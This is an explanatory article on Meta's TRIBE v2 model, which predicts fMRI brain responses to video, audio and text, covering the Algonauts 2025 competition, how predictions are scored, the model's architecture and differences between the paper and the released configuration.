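# TRIBE v2: Meta's model that predicts human brain responses to video, sound and language

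## What is TRIBE v2, and what does it mean to predict a brain response?

TRIBE v2 is an AI model that predicts how a human brain responds to a video, a sound recording or a text. For each second of the stimulus, it predicts the activity that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a type of brain scan, would record at about 20,000 points on the surface of a typical person's brain. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, released the model on 26 March 2026. The name is short for "TRImodal Brain Encoder", and the three modes are video, audio and language. The phrase comes from the title of *TRIBE*, the paper on an earlier model that won a prediction competition in 2025.

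### The release and Meta's claims

The paper on TRIBE v2 is *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, by d'Ascoli, Rapin and six colleagues (2026). A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. "In silico" means on a computer. Along with the paper, Meta published the code, the weights (the numbers set during training, which others need to run the model) and a demo website that shows predicted brain responses beside measured ones. The licence allows non-commercial use. The version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv is dated 7 May 2026.

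In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta called the model a "digital twin of human neural activity". The company wrote that researchers could use it to test theories "without requiring human subjects" and that it might speed up breakthroughs in treating neurological disorders.

These claims are somewhat overstated. A digital twin usually means a simulation of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that engineers keep updated with readings from the real thing. TRIBE v2 as released predicts the response of an average person, not a particular individual, and d'Ascoli and colleagues use the milder phrase "digital model" in the paper. Meta also qualified its claim about doing without human subjects, writing later in the same announcement only that researchers would not need them "in every experiment". Jean-Rémi King, who co-wrote the paper, and other researchers interviewed for IBM Think's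 *The brain in the machine* cautioned that any such prediction still requires experimental testing.

Medical use is still a hope. King told IBM Think that he foresees earlier diagnosis of brain disorders, treatments better suited to the patient, and less reliance on expensive scanners. But the recordings used for TRIBE v2 come from healthy volunteers, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say the model does not yet cover clinical conditions.

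Meta also advertised a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* gives 70,000 locations for TRIBE v2 against 1,000 for its predecessor, which would account for the figure. The May version of the paper has only 20,484 points on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and 8,802 in deeper structures. That is about 29 times as many as the predecessor had, which is still a large increase but does not support the 70-fold figure.

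Most of the early press coverage stayed close to the announcement. heise online's *Meta FAIR* repeated the word "twin" in its headline, though its reporter added that research could do without test subjects "at least in a first step". Both heise online and The Decoder wrote that Meta had trained the model on more than 700 people, but Meta used most of those volunteers only to test it. Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI* got the name wrong ("TRansfomer for In-silico Brain Experiments") and described the model as "decoding" brain activity, which is the reverse of what TRIBE v2 does. The tone had changed by November, when The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain how brains work.

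Meta does not appear to have released a successor to TRIBE v2. The related work from May 2026 on Meta's publication page for the paper is a software package, NeuralSet, and a set of benchmarks, NeuralBench. Outside researchers were still testing v2 in September 2026, in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026).

### What an fMRI scanner records

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An fMRI scanner detects this activity indirectly, through the changes in the blood that follow it. Active tissue uses oxygen, nearby vessels widen, and more oxygen-rich blood flows in than the tissue needs. Blood with oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood without it, and the scanner measures the difference. Neuroscientists call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

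The BOLD signal peaks roughly five seconds after the event that caused it, so if a door slams 20 seconds into a film, the signal in the viewer's auditory cortex peaks at about second 25. D'Ascoli and colleagues account for this delay by shifting the stimulus relative to the scan, so TRIBE v2 predicts the scan from second 0 to second T using the stimulus from second −5 to second T − 5. The shift aligns each peak with the event that caused it, but it cannot restore timing detail lost in the slow blood response. Two sounds a tenth of a second apart produce a single peak in the signal, so a model trained on fMRI learns to predict one peak rather than two.

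A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The cortex is a sheet that folds differently in each person, so researchers usually transfer the voxel readings to a standard map of the cortical surface, where each point represents corresponding places in different people's brains. These points are called vertices, and the map TRIBE v2 uses has 20,484 of them. For eight structures below the cortex, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, the model predicts voxel readings directly. Researchers often average many neighbouring vertices into a patch called a parcel, which gives a steadier signal but a coarser picture. The predecessor of TRIBE v2 made predictions only for parcels, and it covered 1,000 of them.

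A single scan is a poor record of how a brain responds to a film. Heartbeat, head movement and scanner faults distort it, as The Decoder's report explains, and so do the viewer's unrelated thoughts. Researchers therefore usually scan many people watching the same film and average the results. Averaging across 100 people shrinks disturbances that vary randomly from person to person to about a tenth, because random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of recordings. This leaves the group response, the part of the activity that viewers share.

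TRIBE v2 predicts this average unless a user adapts it to a particular person. In the code's instructions, Meta describes the output as a prediction for the "average" subject. Such a prediction can be less noisy than a real scan, but it leaves out everything specific to the individual.

### Encoding, decoding and embeddings

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus, while a decoding model uses recorded brain activity to work out what a person saw, heard or meant to write. Meta's Brain2Qwerty, the subject of its *From Brain Waves to Words* in June 2026, is a decoder that turns brain signals into text. TRIBE v2 is an encoder. It needs only video, sound or text to make a prediction, not a brain recording, so it cannot by itself read anyone's thoughts, as Neuroscience News also told its readers.

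*Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* (2026), a paper on a different kind of model called PINC-Flow, describes TRIBE v2 more exactly as a model that maps a stimulus to a "deterministic, group-level BOLD trajectory". Deterministic means that the same clip always yields the same prediction. PINC-Flow instead samples from a range of possible recordings, and it works from a written description of the experiment that can include what the participants had to do.

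TRIBE v2 has no input for a task, so it predicts the brain response of someone who only watches and listens. The outside researchers who tried in September to repeat an fMRI study of visualizations could give the model only the images, while the human participants had also answered a multiple-choice question about each one. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, writing that the model treats the brain as a passive observer.

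TRIBE v2 uses other AI models to process the stimulus before it predicts brain activity. A raw film is a long series of pixel values, and a single pixel reveals little about whether the scene shows a face or a street. These other models, trained on large amounts of text, sound or video, convert the stimulus into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in which similar things tend to have similar values. Llama 3.2, the language model that TRIBE v2 uses for text, represents each word by 2,048 numbers. These numbers also depend on the words before it, so "bank" gets a different list after "river" than after "savings".

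TRIBE v2 takes its embeddings from three existing models of this kind, one each for text, audio and video. d'Ascoli and colleagues kept them frozen, so training on brain data did not change their weights. Only the part that turns embeddings into brain activity learned from the scans. The researchers chose this design to keep the predictions robust when the stimulus differs from the training material.

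### How to score a prediction

For every location in the brain, a prediction is a line that rises and falls over time, and so is the measurement. The Pearson correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely the two lines rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one line is the mirror image of the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the same shape). Here is a made-up example for one location over six seconds, in which both lines have a mean of 3:

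| Second | Predicted | Measured | Predicted minus mean | Measured minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The products add up to 5. To get *r*, we divide this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Both of those sums are 12, so *r* = 5/√(12 × 12) = 5/12, or about 0.42. The prediction matches the early rise but peaks at second 4, when the measured signal dips. Doubling all the predicted values would not change *r*, because correlation depends on the shape of the line, not its scale. A high correlation therefore does not show that a model predicts the size of a response correctly.

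Six seconds is far too short for a real test, because two unrelated lines of that length often reach a correlation of 0.42 by chance. d'Ascoli and colleagues compute the correlation over whole recordings that they kept out of training, separately for each parcel and person. They then average these correlations to get what they call the encoding score.

The first TRIBE model won its competition with an average correlation of 0.21, and TRIBE v2 reaches nearly 0.4 against the group response in its best test. If the predicted and measured responses were plotted as two lines, most people would struggle to see any relationship at 0.2, and would notice some of the larger swings coinciding at 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the measured variation that the prediction accounts for (after the best rescaling), which is 4 per cent at 0.2 and 16 per cent at 0.4. By chance, both lines would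 be on the same side of their averages 50 per cent of the time. For signals with bell-shaped variation, this rises to 56 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 63 per cent at 0.4.

The 0.21 comes from comparing predictions with the noisy recordings of four individuals, while the 0.4 comes from comparing them with an average over many people, which removes most of the noise. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't mean that accuracy doubled from one model to the next.

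Noise also limits the score any model can reach on a given set of recordings, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. If half the variation in a recording is noise, even a perfect prediction of the other half correlates with the whole recording at only about 0.71. Outside researchers therefore plot TRIBE v2's scores with an estimate of the ceiling, as in *RABBiT* (2026), a paper on a competing model for speech.

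### The older method

Before models of this type, researchers usually predicted brain responses by linear regression. They described the stimulus by a set of features, such as the loudness of the sound or, more recently, the numbers in an embedding. For one location in one person's brain, they then looked for the weights that made a weighted sum of those features, a few seconds earlier, match the recorded signal as closely as possible:

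predicted signal at time *t* = *w*₁ × feature 1 at (*t* − 5) + *w*₂ × feature 2 at (*t* − 5) + …

They repeated this for every location, started again for each person, and tested the weights on part of the recording they had set aside. d'Ascoli and colleagues name three limits of this approach. It is linear, so a feature always adds the same amount to the prediction, whatever else is happening in the film, but the relation between AI embeddings and brain activity is known to be more complex. It is specific to one person, task and brain area, so nothing learned from one volunteer's scans improves the predictions for another. It also mostly handles one kind of input at a time, so it can't explain how the brain combines a voice with a moving mouth.

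Irani and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* that training a separate encoder for each subject and dataset leaves each encoder with very little data. They built one that learns jointly from many people and scanners, but it predicts responses only to still images. d'Ascoli and colleagues call it the closest work to their own approach, which adds sound, language and the passage of time.

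## How did the first TRIBE model win the Algonauts 2025 competition?

The Algonauts Project runs a competition every two years in which teams build models that predict human brain activity. In July 2025, a team of five from Meta placed first of 263 teams with TRIBE, the model that preceded TRIBE v2. The other leading teams used similar components, and some or all of Meta's small lead may have come from averaging the predictions of 1,000 models.

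### The task and the rules

Earlier rounds of the competition used still images and short videos. In *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), Gifford, Bersch and colleagues announced a switch to long films with sound and speech. The recordings came from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling in Montreal and covered four people, each of whom spent almost 80 hours watching the sitcom *Friends* and various films in the scanner:

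| Material | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, seasons 1 to 6 | 55 | Training |
| *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the nature documentary *Life* | 10 | Training |
| *Friends*, season 7 | 10 | Test, first phase |
| Six unfamiliar films and programmes | 2 | Test, final phase |

The scanner took a reading every 1.49 seconds, and the organisers averaged the signal within 1,000 brain parcels. Teams received the films and brain recordings for the training material, but only the films for the test material. They uploaded their predictions to a server that held the test recordings.

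The first phase lasted six months and allowed unlimited attempts. The final phase lasted one week and allowed at most ten attempts, and teams learned which films it involved only when it began. The organisers chose the winners on the final phase alone, because models with similar scores on familiar material can perform differently on new material. Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025) reported in *VIBE* that they won the first phase with 0.3198, against 0.3195 for TRIBE, but TRIBE overtook them on the unfamiliar films in the final phase.

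The server scored each entry by computing a correlation for every parcel, film and person, then averaging over parcels, films and people, in that order. Teams could use any existing AI model and any data except recordings of brain responses to the test material. Gifford and colleagues' baseline, a linear model, scored 0.20 on *Friends* season 7 and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

### The results

TRIBE scored 0.2146 in the final phase, more than twice the baseline. NCG (with the model VIBE) and SDA, two teams from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, came second and third respectively. MedARC, a medical AI research group, came fourth, and a laboratory at the University of Arkansas came fifth.

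| Person scanned | Meta (TRIBE) | NCG (VIBE) | SDA | MedARC | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 0.2381 | 0.2353 | 0.2233 | 0.2295 | 0.2306 |
| Subject 2 | 0.2105 | 0.2046 | 0.2072 | 0.2003 | 0.2010 |
| Subject 3 | 0.2377 | 0.2268 | 0.2271 | 0.2300 | 0.2240 |
| Subject 5 | 0.1720 | 0.1718 | 0.1798 | 0.1743 | 0.1662 |
| Average | 0.2146 | 0.2096 | 0.2094 | 0.2085 | 0.2055 |

In *TRIBE*, Meta's researchers call their margin substantial because the gap between first and second place (0.0050) is larger than the gap between second and fifth (0.0041). Both gaps are tiny. Squaring the average scores gives roughly 4.6 per cent of the measured variation for TRIBE and 4.4 per cent for the runner-up. SDA and MedARC both did better than TRIBE on Subject 5, whose responses every team found hardest to predict.

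TRIBE's scores varied much more from film to film:

| Film or programme | TRIBE's score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 (first phase) | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* (animated film) | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-Partout* (children's programme in French) | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (stick-figure animation) | 0.1924 |
| *Planet Earth* (nature documentary) | 0.1886 |
| Charlie Chaplin (silent, black and white) | 0.1686 |

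The low score on *Planet Earth* is a little surprising, since the training material included a similar documentary, *Life*. But MedARC's model had trouble with this genre too. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 0.19 on *Life* when it was kept out of training, compared with 0.25 on *Hidden Figures*. The team pointed out that *Life* has no human characters or storyline.

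The first TRIBE model won the competition, which ended eight months before Meta released v2. People often credit v2 with the win, partly because the paper on v2 is inconsistent. In the main text, d'Ascoli and colleagues write that an "earlier iteration" won, but in the caption of their results table they give first place to TRIBE v2. The scores in that table match the 2025 model's scores for each person, so the 0.2146 is not a measure of v2's accuracy. The dates add to the confusion, because the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper on the first model, *TRIBE*, for its 2026 meeting.

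### How the rival entries differed

In *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025), Scotti and Tripathy, two members of the MedARC team, compared the leading entries. All the teams that published a report began by running the films through existing AI models for video, sound and language. They differed in how they predicted brain activity from the resulting embeddings.

TRIBE used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can use other moments of the film when predicting the response to one moment. NCG used two transformers, one to merge video, sound and text at each moment and one to link the moments together. NCG also trained separate models for the visual cortex and for the default mode network, a group of regions most active during rest and inward thought. The separate models added 0.003 to 0.004 to its score. Letting the model look ahead in the film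 added another 0.002. Schad and colleagues suggest this is because viewers' brains anticipate what is coming, but such a small gain could also arise because neighbouring moments of a film resemble each other.

SDA used recurrent networks, an older design that processes the film step by step and retains information from earlier steps. In *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025) wrote that they also tried a transformer but dropped it because it brought no meaningful gain. Their entry had the highest score for any single parcel, 0.63 averaged over the four people, against 0.60 for the nearest competitor.

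MedARC's entry was the simplest. It applied only linear steps to the features from existing AI models, first taking a weighted average of each feature over about 67 seconds of film, then a weighted sum of those averages for each parcel. One such model took less than two minutes to train and scored 0.203 on the unfamiliar films, which would have placed sixth. Scotti and Tripathy conclude that architecture "didn't really matter".

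Two of the teams improved their scores too late to count, though neither would have beaten TRIBE. NCG reached 0.2125 after fixing minor bugs and reworking its training, and MedARC reached 0.2117 by averaging more models, which would have put it second. MedARC also found a loophole: the server showed each team its score on every film, so a team could combine its best earlier attempts for each one. This would have raised MedARC's entry from 0.2085 to 0.2105, although Torrico Villanueva and colleagues admit that it partly defeats the aim of finding one model that works for everything.

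### What the parts of TRIBE contributed

Meta's researchers also removed parts of TRIBE and retrained it to see how much each part mattered, a procedure called ablation. They tested these versions on sessions kept out of training but taken from the same series and films, so the scores are higher than in the final phase. The full model scored 0.31. Training a separate model for each person lowered the score to 0.29, and removing the transformer lowered it to 0.23. Removing video, sound or text also lowered it.

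Training on several people together seems to help, but only modestly. MedARC saw a similar gain with its own model, which scored 0.304 on *Friends* season 6 with joint training and 0.294 without it.

MedARC's success makes the large drop without the transformer harder to explain. The transformer probably matters because it is the part of TRIBE that passes information between moments. Without it, the model can do little to account for the slow blood response or use earlier scenes. MedARC's linear model dropped even more, from 0.304 to 0.200, when the team removed its weighted average over time. So a model of this kind needs some way to combine information across time, but it doesn't have to be a transformer.

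The signal from a scanner drifts slowly during a session, and d'Ascoli and colleagues later found that a model given long stretches of film can exploit this drift to raise its score. They saw this mainly in two other datasets and removed the drift from all the data for v2. The competition's preprocessing left the drift in, so it may have inflated the entries' scores somewhat.

Meta also randomly hid some of the inputs during training so that TRIBE could handle a silent film or a podcast. Scotti and Tripathy think this probably helped with the Chaplin film. Any benefit was limited, because a version of MedARC's model without language features averaged 0.18 on that film, compared with TRIBE's 0.17.

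Meta's researchers report that TRIBE's score also kept rising as they trained it on data from more sessions, and had not reached a plateau. Scotti and Tripathy looked at the same result and thought the curve was flattening.

### The ensemble of 1,000 models

For its final entry, Meta trained 1,000 versions of TRIBE and combined their predictions, a technique known as ensembling. Each version started with different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. Many also had different settings, such as the measure of error used in training. The versions therefore make somewhat different errors, which partly cancel out when their predictions are averaged.

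Meta weighted the average separately for each parcel. If *s*ₘ is the score of model *m* in that parcel on the sessions kept out of training, its weight is

*w*ₘ = exp(*s*ₘ / 0.3) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ / 0.3)

where the sum runs over all 1,000 models. Better models count for more, but not by much. If the scores enter the formula as plain correlations, a model that scores 0.33 gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 0.30, because exp(0.03/0.3) is about 1.11. The result is close to an ordinary average. NCG tried weighted averages too and found them no better than the ordinary kind.

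Scotti and Tripathy believe that TRIBE's ensemble decided first place, and it was probably necessary for winning. NCG gained 0.011 to 0.012 on *Friends* by averaging 20 models, and MedARC gained 0.011 on the unfamiliar films by averaging the best five of 49 models for each parcel. SDA gained about 0.005 in its own tests by averaging 100 models. If TRIBE gained 0.011, a single version would have scored about 0.204, almost the same as MedARC's linear model.

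It is less clear whether the ensemble explains TRIBE's lead, because its rivals also used ensembles. An ensemble of 1,000 models would have to gain noticeably more than one of 20 or 100. MedARC gained another 0.003 by going from five models per parcel to 20, but NCG found little improvement beyond 20. *TRIBE* does not report how one model alone scored on the unfamiliar films, which would help settle the question.

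The ensemble also took a lot of computing power to train. One version of TRIBE took 24 hours on one graphics processor, so 1,000 versions would take nearly three years of processor time at that rate. NCG's whole entry took 60 hours, though on a newer type of processor.

The organisers kept the test open after the competition, and a single model has since beaten Meta's ensemble of a thousand models. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf report scores of 0.217 on the unfamiliar films with one model and 0.227 with an ensemble of 15. They took their embeddings from one AI model that handles video, sound and text together, while TRIBE used a separate model for each.

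### How much of the predictable signal TRIBE captured

To judge how far noise held TRIBE back, Meta's researchers estimated the noise ceiling from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, which each person had watched twice. They treated whatever differed between the two recordings as noise. If ρ_self is the correlation between the two recordings, the formula for the ceiling is

ρ_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self))

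and dividing the model's correlation by this ceiling gives the normalised correlation, ρ_norm = ρ / ρ_max.

If the two recordings correlate at 0.25, the ceiling is √(2/5), or about 0.63. A model that correlates with the recordings at 0.34 would then have a normalised correlation of 0.34/0.63, or 0.54.

TRIBE's actual normalised correlation was also 0.54 on average, and it came close to the ceiling in the areas that process sound and language. *TRIBE* describes this as capturing 54 per cent of the explainable variance, which is an error, because a correlation must be squared to give a share of variance. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016), which Meta cites for the formula, makes this point. The square of 0.54 is 0.29, so the figure should be nearer 30 per cent. In the made-up example, the model explains 11.6 per cent of all the variation (0.34²)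 and a perfect model would explain 40 per cent, so the model captures 29 per cent of the variation that can be explained.

The true share could be higher than 30 per cent, because the formula may overestimate the ceiling. It gives the limit for predicting the average of the two recordings, which contains less noise than either one alone. The limit for a single recording is √ρ_self, which is 0.5 in the example. If Meta compared its predictions with single recordings, as it did in the competition, then 0.54 is an underestimate. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues also warn that corrections of this type give at best a loose upper bound on the ceiling.

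They also predicted each person's brain activity from the recordings of the other three people watching *Life*. These predictions were more accurate across the brain than those of their film-based model, especially in the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention to places and objects. The viewers' brains therefore shared responses to the film that the model had not yet learned to predict.

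## How does TRIBE v2 turn a film or a podcast into a predicted brain response?

TRIBE v2 first uses three existing AI models to convert a film's words, sound and pictures into embeddings. A transformer and an output layer, which Meta trained on brain scans, then convert the embeddings into predicted brain activity for each second of the film. The transformer handles 100 seconds at a time. Suppose a 100-second clip shows two people arguing in a kitchen.

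### Words, sound and pictures

The user gives the model a single file. If the file is a video, the software extracts the soundtrack and runs it through WhisperX, a speech-recognition program, to identify which words the actors speak and when. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, the manual for an outside toolkit that includes the model, describes this preparation.

The words go to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta. With each word, Llama also receives up to 1,024 of the words before it, or about seven minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. If the clip comes from a longer film, the embedding of a word in the kitchen argument can therefore reflect a conversation from several scenes earlier. A longer context seems to help. In *TRIBE*, Meta's researchers report that when they tested the first TRIBE model on text alone, its score kept rising as they lengthened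 the context to 1,024 words. The software then divides the clip into 200 steps of half a second and adds up the embeddings of the words spoken during each step.

The software feeds the soundtrack to Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, in chunks of up to 60 seconds. The model produces 50 embeddings per second, which the software reduces to two per second to match the text.

TRIBE v2 processes the pictures with Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 Giant. At each half-second step, V-JEPA 2 receives 64 frames covering the previous four seconds, so its embeddings can represent a movement, such as someone reaching for a cup, as well as a still scene. It produces an embedding for each small patch of the picture, but d'Ascoli and colleagues use only the average over all the patches to keep the amount of data manageable. The average preserves much of the information about what is in the scene but discards where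 things are. The researchers expect this to reduce accuracy in early visual areas, where each point of the cortex responds to one small part of the field of view.

TRIBE v2 processes a podcast the same way as a film, but without the video. If the user supplies written text, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, and the model processes the recording like a podcast. The model therefore predicts the response of someone listening to a synthetic voice, which differs from the response of someone reading, especially in the visual cortex.

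### From 11,008 numbers to 1,152

Each of the three AI models has dozens of layers, and each layer produces its own embedding. Early layers tend to represent simple properties, such as edges or pitch, and later layers tend to represent more abstract ones, such as the type of scene. Keeping every layer's embedding would produce too many numbers, so d'Ascoli and colleagues divide the layers into groups and average the embeddings within each group. They write that this retains both low-level and high-level information.

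The configuration file that Meta published with the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows that the released version uses only the later half of each model's layers. It divides them into two groups, one from 50 to 75 per cent of the way through the model and the other from there to the end. Information about edges or pitch therefore reaches TRIBE v2 only if these later layers preserve it. Any loss of edge information may further weaken predictions for early visual areas, which the researchers already expect to be weaker because of averaging over the picture.

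An outside developer converted the weights for another programming language, and the notes to that version, Hugging Face's *TRIBE v2*, give the number of values at each half-second step:

| Input | AI model | Numbers per group | Both groups together | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 6,144 | 384 |
| Sound | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 384 |
| Pictures | V-JEPA 2 Giant | 1,408 | 2,816 | 384 |
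| Total | | | 11,008 | 1,152 |

The last column comes from a linear projection, the first part of TRIBE v2 that Meta trained on brain scans. Each of the 384 numbers for the words is a weighted sum of all 6,144 original numbers, and training adjusts the weights to keep the information that helps predict brain activity. The software then rescales the three sets of numbers so that none dominates because its values are larger, and joins them end to end. The first TRIBE model kept 1,024 numbers per input at this point, so v2 compresses the film more, even though it predicts activity at far more locations.

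The kitchen clip is now a table with 200 rows, one per half-second, and 1,152 columns.

### Linking one moment to another

So far, apart from the context built into the embeddings, each row describes its own half-second. The transformer lets the rows exchange information. It has eight layers, and each layer contains eight "attention heads" that work in parallel. From every row, a head computes three lists of 144 numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The head's output for row *i* is a weighted average of the values from all 200 rows:

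output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / 12) / Σ*ₗ* exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₗ / 12)

The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is large when the query from row *i* matches the key from row *j*, and the weights for each row add up to 1. The 12 is the square root of 144 and keeps the exponents from growing too large. If a character slams a door at second 60 because of a remark at second 20, the row for second 60 can draw on the row for second 20. Attention alone ignores order, so the model also adds numbers that mark each row's position in the clip. Since every row contains words, sound and pictures, the transformer can also learn how a voice and a moving mouth together affect the brain.

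After the transformer, the software averages each pair of neighbouring rows, which leaves 100 rows, one per second. Because the blood response is slow, the row for second 20 of the clip predicts the scan at second 25. The software does not correct its output for this shift, as Meta's instructions in GitHub's *TRIBE v2* explain, so anyone comparing the predictions with a real scan has to move them five seconds later.

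The prediction for a given moment can also depend on later parts of the recording. D'Ascoli and colleagues note that the sound embeddings contain information about the future because Wav2Vec-BERT processes a whole chunk at once, so the embedding for second 5 can reflect a scream at second 50. They add that the word and video embeddings contain information only about the past. In the released configuration, however, the transformer lets each row draw on later rows as well as earlier ones, whatever the input.

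Using the next few seconds of the clip is reasonable, because by second 25 the blood has already begun to respond to what happened at seconds 21 to 23. But using moments further ahead gives the model information that a first-time viewer would not have, which could distort simulated experiments. If a researcher changes the end of the clip, the predicted response to the beginning may change too, which cannot happen in a real viewer. TRIBE v2 is therefore a poor tool for studying how the brain anticipates events.

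The software splits a full-length film's timeline into 100-second windows, which do not overlap in the released configuration. The transformer processes each window separately, so it receives information from earlier windows only through the embeddings, mainly because of Llama's long context.

### One output layer per person

The clip now consists of 1,152 signals that vary over 100 seconds. The output layer turns them into brain activity. For person *s*, the predicted activity at point *p* and second *t* is

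*ŷ*ₚ(*t*) = *b*ₚ + *w*ₚ,₁ *z*₁(*t*) + *w*ₚ,₂ *z*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₚ,₁₁₅₂ *z*₁₁₅₂(*t*)

where the *z* values are the signals from the transformer, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to that person. This is the same kind of weighted sum that the older linear models used, but here the features come from a transformer that learned from everyone's scans.

The description by d'Ascoli and colleagues implies that each person needs 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million, to connect the 1,152 signals to the 20,484 points. The released model uses 2,048 × 20,484 weights per person, or about 42 million, because its configuration adds a step that expands the 1,152 signals to 2,048 before the output layer. This setting expands the signals even though its name, "low_rank_head", suggests compression. The 2,048 signals contain no new information because each is a weighted sum of the original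 1,152.

In the paper, the transformer also receives a list of numbers that identifies the person, so it could in principle process the same film differently for different people. The released configuration turns this off, so the transformer produces the same 1,152 signals for everyone, and only the output layers that combine those signals differ from person to person. If one viewer pays attention and another doesn't, the model can represent this only as a lasting difference between their brains, not as a change in attention from one scene to the next.

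### How the model learned to predict an average brain

The model has no output layer for a new person. Researchers can train one on that person's scans as part of fine-tuning, but most users have no scans and want a prediction for people in general. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore added an "unseen subject" layer. During training, the software used this shared layer instead of the person's own layer 10 per cent of the time. This trained the shared layer to predict scans from all 25 training volunteers without information about whose scan each one was.

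Training penalises squared errors, and the single guess with the smallest total squared error is the mean. Suppose three people respond to a door slam with activity of 1, 2 and 6. A guess of 3, the mean, gives squared errors of 4, 1 and 9, for a total of 14. A guess of 2 gives 1, 0 and 16, for a total of 17. The shared layer therefore learns something close to the average response of the training volunteers. When the location of a brain area varies slightly between people, the average is likely to show a wider and weaker patch of activity than any one brain would.

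Only this average version is available to download. The code stores the shared layer as one extra entry in the list of people, as Docs.rs' *tribev2 0.0.2* shows, so the model had 26 output layers during training. The published file is 709 megabytes. At the usual four bytes per weight, that is room for about 177 million weights, which matches the following sizes, calculated from the configuration:

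| Part of the model | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Projections from embeddings to 1,152 numbers | 4.2 |
| Position markers | 1.2 |
| Transformer | 127.4 |
| Expansion to 2,048 numbers | 2.4 |
| One output layer | 42.0 |
| Total | 177.2 |

The 26 output layers alone would take up more than four gigabytes. The notes to the converted version also list a single "average subject". Outside researchers therefore cannot reproduce Meta's predictions for the individual volunteers without retraining the model.

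### Coping with missing inputs

Like the first TRIBE model, v2 can handle silent films and podcasts because it was trained with some of its inputs hidden. This technique, called modality dropout, randomly replaces entire inputs with zeros. Each input had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced, and if all three were selected at once, the software repeated the random selection.

As a result, the model received all three inputs in about 35 per cent of cases. It lost one input in 45 per cent and two in 19 per cent. (The chance of keeping all three is 0.7³, or 0.343. Dividing by 0.973, the chance that at least one remains, gives 0.35.) The standard version of the first TRIBE model dropped each input less often, 20 per cent of the time.

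Modality dropout also makes the model less likely to rely too much on one input. In a film, the words and the sound of the speech carry much of the same information, so the model could learn to predict activity in the language areas from the words alone. Hiding the words some of the time forces it to learn from the sound too.

### Training and computing cost

Before training, the researchers rescaled the signal at each point to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every scanning session. A predicted value of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above that point's average. It does not measure the amount of oxygen or the number of active neurons, and a higher value in one area than in another does not show that the first area is more active.

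Training minimized the mean squared error, the average of (*ŷ* − *y*)² over all points and seconds, where *ŷ* is the predicted activity and *y* is the measured activity. The software repeatedly predicted the scans for a small batch of 100-second windows, computed the error, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate, which sets the size of these adjustments, rose to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training and then gradually declined. Training ran for up to 15 passes through the data (epochs).

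Meta reports the encoding score rather than the squared error. Unlike the encoding score, the squared error penalises predicted swings that are too large or too small. The researchers used the encoding score on held-out recordings to decide when to stop training.

The published configuration differs from the paper in several details:

| Setting | Paper | Released configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per word from Llama | 2,048 | 3,072 |
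| Numbers per step from V-JEPA 2 | 1,280 | 1,408 |
| Weights in one person's output layer | 23.6 million | 42.0 million |
| Person's identity given to the transformer | Yes | No |
| Windows per batch | 16 | 8 |
| Early stopping | After 3 epochs without improvement | None |

Some of these differences are probably harmless. The name of the published file, "best", suggests that Meta kept the best-scoring version from the whole run, which would have much the same effect as stopping early. The numbers 2,048 and 1,280 also appear in *TRIBE*, so the researchers may have copied them from the earlier paper. The missing identity input, however, does change the design. It is unclear whether the scores in the paper come from exactly the model that Meta released, and anyone who tries to reproduce them will probably get slightly different scores.

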